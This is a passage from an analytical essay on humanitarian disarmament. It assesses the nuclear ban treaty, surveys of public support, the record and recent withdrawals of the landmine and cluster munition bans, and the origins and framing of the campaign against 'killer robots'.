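Doctors still make this argument. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) at a UN conference in December 2026. Her statement, published by IPPNW (2026), began with what medicine does "when there is no cure". Survivors support the argument with their own experience. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), Setsuko Thurlow, who was thirteen when the United States bombed Hiroshima, told the same conference how her sister and her sister's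 four-year-old child begged for water before they died.

Austria's pledge to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons presented a ban as an extension of existing ones. Treaties already prohibited biological and chemical weapons, so nuclear weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction without a general ban. Several American allies replied that the NPT left no such gap. But the phrase, like "unacceptable harm" in 2007, was vague enough for governments to support without committing themselves to a particular treaty, and 127 eventually did.

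### ICAN and the 2017 vote

The main coalition was the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which members of the physicians' group had founded in Australia in 2007 on the model of the landmine campaign. It was named for abolition, which only the nuclear powers could carry out, but from about 2013 it concentrated on a ban treaty that other states could write by themselves. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had argued for a total ban on cluster munitions, were among those who argued for going ahead without the nuclear powers.

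This change probably mattered more than any slogan. Krause lists vague goals and the absence of state engagement among the obstacles to such campaigns. The old demand for a world without nuclear weapons had faced both obstacles, but a ban treaty was something a foreign ministry in Vienna or Mexico City could work on.

In August 2016 a UN working group recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, after Australia insisted on a vote. The General Assembly agreed that December, and the talks took about four weeks in 2017. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. Dutch campaigners had collected more than 45,000 signatures to get a debate in parliament, which then told the government to attend. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained. The Dutch government objected that the text was incompatible with NATO membership, had weak verification and might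 undermine the NPT.

The treaty prohibits members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may disarm first and then join, or join and then disarm on an agreed schedule. Members are to choose later who would verify the disarmament. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, point out that none of the 122 governments that voted for the treaty had nuclear weapons or was protected by another country's. Kazakhstan is a debatable exception because it is a military ally of Russia.

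### Membership and the first review

By late 2026 the treaty had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Some governments that voted for it later decided not to join. Sweden chose not to sign in 2019 and joined NATO five years later. Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach a tipping point once a third of all states have adopted it, and 75 is more than a third. But they also require some of those states to be "critical" ones, which here must mean states that have nuclear weapons or rely on them. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties also lack the great powers, but several governments that had made or used those weapons did join.

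The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and 46 other non-members came as observers, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Members set up a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for assistance and clean-up. They also warned about AI in nuclear command systems and asked the nuclear powers to keep those systems under human control.

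The ban treaty's members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)). The NPT's review conference had failed to reach consensus in May, for the third time in a row. Consensus was easier for the ban treaty's members, because they agree about nuclear weapons and have none to give up.

### The case that the treaty is working

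Supporters never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. A few months after the vote, The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017) explained that the main aim was to stigmatise the weapons and so pressure their owners to disarm. Some signs suggest that the nuclear powers took the treaty seriously. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations, and in 2020 it asked governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. However, US officials may have worried more about divisions in their alliances than about stigma.

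Supporters also cite divestment. In January 2018 the Dutch pension fund ABP, one of Europe's largest, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changing attitudes in society, including internationally. But Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding such companies more than ten years before the treaty. Divestment is also unlikely to slow production, since the companies' customers are governments that treat the weapons as a priority. Nuclear-armed states increased their spending on nuclear weapons again in 2026, according to Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament: Familiar Setbacks, Fresh Responses* (2026).

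The treaty has given campaigners in allied countries something specific to demand, but their governments have conceded little. Germany and Norway observed the members' first two meetings, then stayed away from the third in 2025. Japan has never attended one. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that it would not observe the review conference either, and that progress required nuclear-armed states to be involved (News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*). *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that his government was also considering an emergency exception to its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

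Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, claimed two recent successes with nuclear powers. Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and France widened its compensation law for test victims during it. The timing suggests the campaign may have helped, but veterans and test victims had pressed both governments for decades, and neither step affects the weapons themselves.

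### What surveys have measured

Baron and colleagues surveyed 1,333 people in Japan in August 2019. In one group, which read a short description of the treaty, 75 per cent said Japan should join. Four other groups first read an argument against joining, and their support ranged from 72 to 75 per cent. The survey began on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have raised the figures a little. A poll by the broadcaster NHK, published in 2019, found 66 per cent in favour.

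Americans were much easier to persuade. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a similar experiment on 1,219 people in the United States. The table shows how much each argument reduced support for joining, as recalculated from the original data in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh, 2023).

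| Argument against joining | Fall in American support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | 19.1 |
| The United States needs the weapons for protection | 17.0 |
| Most people like you oppose the treaty | 10.4 |
| The treaty could undermine the NPT | 8.4 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the last effect may be zero and the gap between the first two is too small to be meaningful. Without any of these arguments, about 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men supported joining, so either of the first two arguments could turn a clear majority into roughly an even split. Respondents did not hear a campaigner's reply, which might have won some of them back. The arguments lowered Americans' support for the treaty but hardly changed their views of nuclear weapons in general.

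Support for joining also depends on what people think it involves. In September 2020, pollsters offered 1,603 Dutch adults several conditions for joining. Fifty-nine per cent favoured joining only when all the nuclear-weapon states did, 48 per cent favoured joining regardless of what others did, and 13 per cent ruled it out. In a poll that simply asked about joining, many of the 59 per cent would count as supporters, even though their condition is far from being met.

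Other experiments have tested how strongly people object to the weapons themselves. *Atomic Aversion* found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using them and cared mainly about military usefulness. More recently, Allison, Herzog and Sukin found that the type of weapon affected Americans' judgements even when expected casualties and effectiveness were the same (Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*). Specific information about the harm also seems to make Americans less willing to support nuclear use, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, although that organisation campaigns against the weapons. These results suggest that nuclear weapons carry some stigma and that campaigners can add to it, but they do not show that the treaty produced any of it.

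In an experiment on British parliamentarians and British and American government employees, public support for a nuclear strike made participants more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons (Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025)). This supports ICAN's belief that public attitudes matter, but it also means that a frightened or angry public could weaken officials' restraint.

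### The case against it

Critics of the ban can point to the more than 12,000 warheads that remain, a total that is likely to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The ban neither caused nor prevented any of this. Most of the reduction from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow.

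The critics' other main complaint is that the pressure falls mostly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby parliaments in The Hague or London and win over voters in Japan, but they cannot do the same in Pyongyang and have little chance in Moscow or Beijing. If the campaign succeeded only where it can operate, it would disarm some countries and leave their rivals armed. The treaty outlaws nuclear threats such as those Russia has made during its war in Ukraine, but binds only its members, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* observes. At their first meeting, in June 2022, the members condemned all nuclear threats without naming Russia.

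A government risks little by endorsing the goal of banning nuclear weapons, as China shows. On 19 November 2026, at a summit with the American and Russian presidents, Xi Jinping said that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", according to ICAN. Eleven days later China boycotted the conference of the treaty that bans them. Chinese campaigners cannot use Xi's words against him in the way that British campaigners used their government's defence of cluster munitions against it.

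### Why evidence of harm was not enough

Britain had defended its cluster munitions by saying that they rarely left duds, so a count of duds in Lebanon could prove it wrong. Nuclear powers defend their weapons as a deterrent, which depends on a nuclear explosion being terrible. A government can therefore accept everything the doctors said at Oslo and still conclude that the weapons prevent wars. The humanitarian argument persuaded states that already wanted disarmament and gave them a reason to act without the rest, but it did not rebut the case for deterrence.

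Campaigners have responded by attacking deterrence directly. The 2026 declaration refers to "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The review conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons forever and never use them, even by accident. This argument answers deterrence better than another description of burns would, because a small yearly risk adds up over a century. But nobody can measure that risk well, or count the wars that deterrence may have prevented, so neither side has evidence comparable to that from Lebanon.

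The case shows that a majority of states can outlaw a weapon for themselves over the objections of every state that has it. Japan's refusal to join shows that broad public support in an allied country need not change that country's policy. Nine years after the vote, the treaty has not led to the removal of any warheads, and no government that says it relies on nuclear weapons has joined. It is too early to conclude that this will never change, since the United States took seventeen years to accept most of the landmine ban.

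South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, long before the ban treaty. The Cold War and the fighting in Angola were ending, the apartheid government was preparing to give up power, and its leaders no longer considered the bombs vital. South Africa later joined the treaty, which now forbids it to build more.

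## Whether the landmine and cluster munition bans have held

The landmine and cluster munition treaties, unlike the nuclear ban, have led states to destroy entire stockpiles. But both treaties have lost members since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and casualties from both kinds of weapon have risen.

Most of the figures come from the campaigns. The landmine and cluster munition coalitions merged in 2011 as ICBL-CMC, which publishes a yearly report on each treaty. Neither treaty has an inspectorate, and ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes this research as the "de facto monitoring regime". The reports contain plenty of bad news, although campaigners might be tempted to play down violations.

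The table combines ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) with newer figures from MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) and Mines Action Canada (2026). The figures for landmine stocks and producers date from late 2025.

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Members that have destroyed their stocks | 94 | 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million bomblets |
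| Non-members that make the weapon or keep the option | 12 | 18 |
| Members found to have used it recently | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Casualties recorded in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |

### What members gave up

Most members without an entry in the second row had no stocks to destroy. The exceptions on landmines are Greece and Ukraine, which should have finished destroying their stocks by 2008 and 2010 respectively but still have mines. No member of the cluster munition treaty has declared stocks left to destroy. But the 179 million bomblets that members destroyed amount to at most about a quarter of what charities thought the United States alone held in 2008.

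Members of the cluster munition treaty have a better record on use than members of the mine treaty. No member of the cluster munition treaty is confirmed to have used, made or transferred the weapons since joining. Cluster munitions were used in northern Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but investigators have not established who used them. Among members of the mine treaty, Ukraine has used mines during its war with Russia. Thailand accused Cambodia in July 2025 of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, also laid mines in ten member states.

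### Casualties

The yearly landmine reports give the following totals, rounded for the earlier years.

| Year | People killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,000 |
| 2013 | Under 3,500 |
| 2020 | About 7,100 |
| 2022 | About 4,700 |
| 2023 | About 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties reached their low point in 2013. The treaty was only partly responsible for the fall before then, because several heavily mined countries had also stopped fighting. The totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and homemade mines, and homemade mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

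Countries outside the treaty account for much of the recent rise in casualties. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, together half the world total. Myanmar's figure was lower than in 2024, but Syria's rose by 587, nearly as much as the worldwide increase of 650. Syria's rise came as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government and walked into old minefields. The five European withdrawals from the treaty cannot explain the increase, since the first took effect only in the last days of 2025.

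More worrying for the treaty is the rise in injuries from factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapon governments had in mind in 1997. The number of people hurt by them tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest since 2011.

Countries that have joined the landmine ban clear more mined land than those that have not. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), 95 per cent of the mined land cleared in 2025 was in member states, and Croatia declared itself free of known mines.

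Cluster munition casualties rose much faster, from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, the second-highest total on record according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026). Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties. Many attacks go uncounted, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Campaigners had focused on leftover duds when they compared the weapon to landmines, but with a large war under way, duds caused only 117 of the recorded casualties and attacks caused 946.

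### Do the bans restrain countries that never joined?

Campaigners say that the bans hold because of stigma. As evidence, ICBL-CMC (2025) pointed out that Israel and Cambodia, which are not in the cluster munition treaty, had protested when other forces allegedly used the weapon against them. This is weak evidence, because governments protest about most weapons used on their territory. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, although it had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them.

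Production is a better test. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and that all but Argentina have joined the treaty banning them. So the stigma seems to have stopped very little production in countries that stayed out. It may have stopped more production of landmines. The United States, Israel and Egypt never joined the mine treaty, yet none is on ICBL-CMC's list of twelve countries that make mines or keep the option to make them.

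The best-studied case is American landmine policy. Bower traced the steps that led Obama to nearly accept the ban in 2014. Successive administrations conceded a little more of the humanitarian argument to deflect campaigners' criticism. Having agreed that mines were a problem, they looked for alternatives and gradually changed military doctrine, tactics and purchasing. These changes narrowed later officials' choices, so the campaign's arguments influenced policy partly by changing what the armed forces bought and trained for.

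The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan may have made the concessions easier, since American troops there had little use for minefields. Later presidents reversed the policy more than once. In January 2020 the Trump administration dropped Obama's restrictions and let commanders anywhere in the world use mines that deactivate themselves. President Biden restored most of the limits in June 2022 and promised not to export anti-personnel mines. On 20 November 2024 his administration announced that it was sending some to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty, which forbids members to acquire mines, so the United States was helping a member to break it.

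The United States still has not joined the treaty, and the halt on mine exports that Congress imposed in 1992 no longer holds in practice. Bower explains how a government outside a treaty can come to behave almost like a member. But a president can drop such a policy without the notice period or parliamentary vote that a member may need to leave the treaty.

### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would also send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. As with the Israeli M85, people argued about the failure rate, which supporters put at 2 or 3 per cent. In *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023), the researcher Will Wright cited a *New York Times* report that the older models going to Ukraine had a failure rate of nearly 15 per cent. He expected the United States to send more than 100,000 shells, which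 would leave well over 100,000 duds even if only 2 per cent of the bomblets failed.

Neither the United States nor Ukraine belongs to the cluster treaty, so the transfers did not break it. Rosert argued that they still violated an international norm. Wright disagreed, arguing that a state that refuses to sign a ban evidently does not think it is doing anything wrong. He thought campaigners had written the law before soldiers accepted the norm behind it. A German officer told him that he would obey the treaty but considered cluster munitions morally acceptable against armoured vehicles away from towns. Wright doubted that the officer would have said the same about chemical weapons.

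One officer's opinion is weak evidence, and Wright's argument does not explain why the weapon's defenders emphasized low failure rates. If they had felt no obligation to limit the harm to civilians, they could have said only that the shells were effective. But having to justify the transfers did not prevent them. According to a summary by Particle News (2025), the United States had made at least seven by October 2024, some apparently through Germany, a treaty member.

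Other members may now become involved in transfers. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, some of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria is a member, and the treaty forbids members to assist in transfers, so the plan would be hard to reconcile with Bulgaria's obligations.

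### The countries that left

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster treaty. Its government argued that a country facing Russia, which uses cluster munitions freely, should not rule out any means of defence. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty. They cited the growing threat from Russia and Belarus and said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced on 1 April that it would follow, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. The five exits from the mine treaty took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make mines again.

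These decisions contradicted what some of the countries' armed forces had said shortly before. The Finnish military wrote in 2022 that it did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons were available and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. The Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no need to leave the treaty.

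They also contradicted the governments' own diplomacy. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to join the mine treaty. That December all five governments voted for the annual UN resolution supporting it, which passed with a record 173 votes in favour and only Russia against. UN votes evidently don't reliably predict what a government will do when it feels threatened.

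The exits were lawful because both treaties let a member leave after six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out. Critics therefore objected mainly on humanitarian grounds. The president of the Red Cross warned that the consensus against mines was "starting to fracture", and the UN Secretary-General said the exits put civilians at risk. More than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against the exits.

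### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave the mine treaty because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, and it plans to resume its obligations after the war. The treaty does not provide for suspension. In 1997 the negotiators refused an American request for a right to withdraw in a national emergency, which is similar to the right Ukraine was now claiming.

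Ukraine cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to justify suspending the mine ban. The convention sometimes allows a state to suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban trusting the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

ICBL-CMC replied that the mine treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and bars withdrawal during a war. The treaty's drafters plainly expected members to fight wars, including ones they had not started, so an invasion is hardly an unforeseen change. ICBL-CMC also claimed that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. That goes too far, because the article provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.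 But the mine treaty's wording still makes Ukraine's case very weak. Ukraine had also accepted American mines months before it announced the suspension.

### The Laos conference and the new members

Members of the cluster munition treaty met in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026 to review how it was working. Bomblets from American bombing more than fifty years ago still kill and injure people in Laos. The members agreed a five-year action plan, and CEOBS praised its stronger environmental commitments in *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

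The head of Cambodia's mine action centre said in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) that the conference also condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. Cambodia is not a member, but the official used the condemnation against Thailand, which had fired the weapons into Cambodia during their 2025 border conflict. He estimated that there were 6 to 7 million bomblets, including M85s. That many would have required tens of thousands of shells, and the estimate comes from one side in the conflict.

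Members were gentler with Lithuania. A draft review that the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) circulated before the meeting described a member's withdrawal as "exercising its national sovereignty", mild language for a treaty that depends on stigma. American opposition, meanwhile, had hardened. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster treaty, and only Russia joined it. The resolution still passed with 138 votes, 25 of them from countries outside the treaty.

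Both treaties are still slowly gaining members. Nigeria joined the cluster treaty in 2023, South Sudan in 2024 and Vanuatu in 2025. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have recently joined the mine treaty. Lebanon's decision is better evidence of the ban's strength than the other two, because Lebanon has fought repeated wars with Israel and might want mines on its border.

### How strong was the stigma?

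A pessimist would say that the stigma failed as soon as members felt seriously threatened. All the countries that left border Russia or its ally Belarus. Many of the mine treaty's 162 remaining members never expected to need mines, so their staying is weak evidence that the stigma works. This fits the sceptics' view in 1997 that governments had given up only weapons they could do without.

But military need does not fully explain the exits, since Estonia's commander saw no reason to leave the mine treaty just three months before his government recommended doing so. Perhaps governments had begun to doubt American protection after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, or wanted to show Russia that they were serious. Norway also borders Russia, though only in the far north, yet it stayed in the mine treaty and criticised the exits. It had helped create both bans, and its reputation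 was more closely tied to them.

The optimistic case is that nearly all members stayed, and those leaving gave formal notice and explained why. Even Ukraine, fighting for its survival, looked for a legal argument instead of ignoring the treaty. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this shows that a stigma still exists, though not how strong it is. About 22 members expressed concern about the exits individually, and the African Group did so jointly. ICBL-CMC itself called the public reaction "relatively muted".

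The evidence suggests the bans have held better among countries that don't fear invasion than among those that do. The destruction of stockpiles may prove harder to reverse than the stigma against the weapons. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the landmine treaty in 2012. When it decided to leave, it had little more than the 12,000 or so it had kept for training.

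## "Killer robots": where the name came from and what it did

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions used the weapons' ordinary names. In 2012, some of the same people founded a campaign against autonomous weapons and called them "killer robots", a name already familiar from newspapers and science fiction. The campaign has since won wide press coverage and the support of thousands of scientists, but thirteen years of UN talks have not produced a treaty.

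### A committee of roboticists

In September 2009 the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on governments to discuss limits on military robots. The founders wanted to prohibit armed robots that decide for themselves whom to kill, limit the range and weapons of remotely controlled drones, keep nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles, and ban robot weapons in space. The first danger they listed was that robots would make wars easier to start. The statement had more in common with Cold War arms control than with humanitarian disarmament.

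A year later, most participants at a workshop in Berlin voted for a longer statement. It required at least one person to be responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force, but left room for exceptions where armies had long used automation. Participants disagreed about details of the text and about the ethics and political strategy behind it, and some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for.

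The phrase "killer robots" was older than the committee. Sparrow used it as the title of a 2007 paper, and journalists were by then already comparing military robots to the Terminator. Carpenter, the political scientist who studies gatekeepers, writes in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that this hype at first held the cause back. Disarmament charities refused to help ICRAC because they worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up fear.

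Article 36, a small British group, became the first charity to call for a ban, in the spring of 2012. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes, who had argued for a total ban on cluster munitions, wrote its statement with one other person. The group pointed out that armies can rarely tell soldiers from civilians with a weapon that goes off when its victim comes near, a familiar argument against landmines. It also compared autonomous weapons to sensor-fuzed weapons, which the cluster munition treaty had exempted four years earlier.

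### Human Rights Watch chooses an argument

The cause got its gatekeeper in November 2012, with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with a Harvard law clinic and subtitled *The Case against Killer Robots*. It divides robotic weapons into three groups according to what people do:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command.
- With a human *on* the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself, but a supervisor can stop it.
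- With a human *out of* the loop, it does so without anyone intervening.

Human Rights Watch wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant weapons with no human in or on the loop and weapons whose human supervisor had too little control to matter. It said such weapons "do not yet exist" but that some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

The definition left out some weapons that already fired by themselves. One was the Phalanx gun, carried on American warships since 1980, which can find, track and shoot down an incoming missile on its own. Human Rights Watch called it "automatic" rather than autonomous because it follows a set routine in a predictable setting. This distinction is weak, since the report also cites a complaint that soldiers have half a second to overrule the land version, which sounds very much like supervision too limited to matter. But leaving the gun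 out was politically sensible, because few governments would have given up a weapon that protects their own sailors.

The report focused mainly on the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, could not judge whether an attack was worth the harm, and would feel no compassion. It also argued that if a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible. The report cited the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war under which "the dictates of public conscience" protect people even where no treaty does. Because the clause refers to public conscience, it gave campaigners a legal reason to pay attention to opinion polls.

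Carpenter welcomed the narrower focus in a post on Duck of Minerva the day the report came out. Earlier critics had confused autonomous weapons with drones and used many different arguments. She thought the protection of civilians was the argument most likely to persuade humanitarian lawyers and armed forces. Mark Gubrud, who had endorsed the Berlin statement, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that the law does not require armies to minimise civilian deaths, only to avoid deaths that are excessive relative to the military gain. If someone built a robot that harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the case for a ban would fail. He predicted that the civilian-protection argument would lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment, and he preferred to argue that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision.

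By the time the report appeared, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and five other organisations had agreed to work together. *Campaigner's Kit* (Hunt, 2019) dates the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to October 2012. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013, when a friendly-looking robot crossed Parliament Square handing out stickers. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) reports that Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, appeared at the launch with Sharkey.

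Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find it puzzling that experienced campaigners chose to target killer robots. The weapons had no victims, no government had offered to lead as Canada and Norway once had, and campaigns on nuclear weapons and on bombing in towns were already competing for money and attention. Some influential people in humanitarian disarmament thought robots might reduce civilian deaths. Still, the issue moved quickly. In May 2013 a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria, and in November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the issue, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records.

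### What counts as a killer robot

The campaign and its founders have changed their definition several times. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) quotes the campaign's wording from 2013 and 2021. The table adds the earlier versions.

| Year | Organisation | Term | What makes a weapon count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | ICRAC | "Armed autonomous unmanned systems" | The machine makes the decision to kill |
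| 2012 | Human Rights Watch | "Fully autonomous weapons" | Nobody intervenes, or supervision is too limited to matter |
| 2013 | The campaign | "Fully autonomous weapons" | It operates without human supervision |
| 2021 | The campaign | "Autonomous weapons" | After activation, sensors rather than a person determine exactly what it hits, where and when |

The word "fully" had caused trouble because even slight human involvement could exclude a weapon from the definition. ICRAC left the word out in July 2014, when it called for a treaty against "autonomous weapon systems" (Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC's new mission statement*). The 2021 wording also weakened the objection that killer robots do not exist. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area that people have chosen until it detects an enemy radar on its own, then dives into the radar.

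The broader definition created a different problem, because a ban on everything it covers would include the Phalanx and similar defences. The campaign now wants to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that use sensors to target people, and to regulate the rest. This position is easier to defend than the original demand but harder to express in a slogan.

"Meaningful human control", which Article 36 put into circulation in 2013, was one of two newer phrases that helped with the change. It shifts attention from what the machine is to what people must do, so nobody has to settle when a missile counts as a robot. A government can also support human control without promising to ban anything. By May 2014 campaigners were using the phrase at the UN, and Hunt's kit calls it "the positive way of framing this goal".

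But each word of "meaningful human control" is open to argument. Sharkey notes in the same kit that some governments speak of "appropriate levels of human control" and others of a "person in the loop". He thinks a person needs enough control to assess the target, whether the attack is necessary, and its likely side effects. The phrase resembles "unacceptable harm", a vague term that negotiators in the cluster munition talks eventually replaced with conditions such as the number and weight of bomblets. Human control is much harder to turn into numbers, because an operator may approve a strike after an hour's thought or after two seconds.

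The other phrase is "digital dehumanisation". In *Digital Dehumanisation*, Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, writes that people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots — they would be processed". She links the weapons to facial recognition and predictive policing, which many people have already encountered. Better sensors would not resolve this objection, because it concerns how a machine treats a person, not how often it makes mistakes. The objection also explains why the campaign wants to ban weapons that target people but might accept some that target radars or missiles. By 2021, the campaign had moved some way towards the argument Gubrud had recommended in 2012.

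### The scientists' letters and "Slaughterbots"

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Solovyeva and Hynek counted 4,502 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories. The letter said less about the law of war than Human Rights Watch had. It warned that the weapons would be ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.

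The heads of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, signed another letter in 2017. A pledge not to help make the weapons, launched in 2018, gained the signatures of 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals. Belfield (2020) argues in *Activism by the AI Community* that researchers had unusual leverage because companies and universities were competing for them. In April 2018, fifty researchers said they would stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that its new centre with the arms company Hanwha would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on them. This is one of the clearer cases of pressure affecting a developer, but it is weak evidence for the power of the name, because the researchers had threatened to end a collaboration that KAIST wanted to keep.

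The Future of Life Institute also made the campaign's best-known film, *Slaughterbots*, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Campaigners showed it in Geneva in November 2017, during the UN talks. In the film, a company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students.

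*Slaughterbots* replaced the walking, talking robot of the cinema with a drone that looked cheap and nearly possible. It also gave the campaign fictional victims, who served the same purpose as the real gas-blinded soldiers on the Red Cross's earlier brochure about laser weapons. The plot raises a difficulty for the film's message, because a treaty could stop arms companies from mass-producing such drones but would do less about a group that built them from commercial parts. Millions of people watched the film, but that doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

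### A name for journalists

Campaigners told Carpenter that they chose "killer robots" mainly to get journalists' attention. They could not avoid science fiction, because reporters and opponents would bring it up anyway. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told her that it was better to mention it first and then talk about the real world.

Campaigners therefore used the term "killer robots" in press releases, but talked about "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and distinction in meetings with governments and military lawyers. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said the campaign had explained in its first press release that it was not about the Terminator. Its mascot was David Wreckham, the friendly robot from the launch, and its logo was a plain design of gears and crosshairs.

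Newspapers used the name and ignored the disclaimers. When the UN held its first expert meeting in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a picture of Robocop, and Reuters used a picture of the Terminator. Carpenter observes in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that the media and independent bloggers, not the campaign, did most of this.

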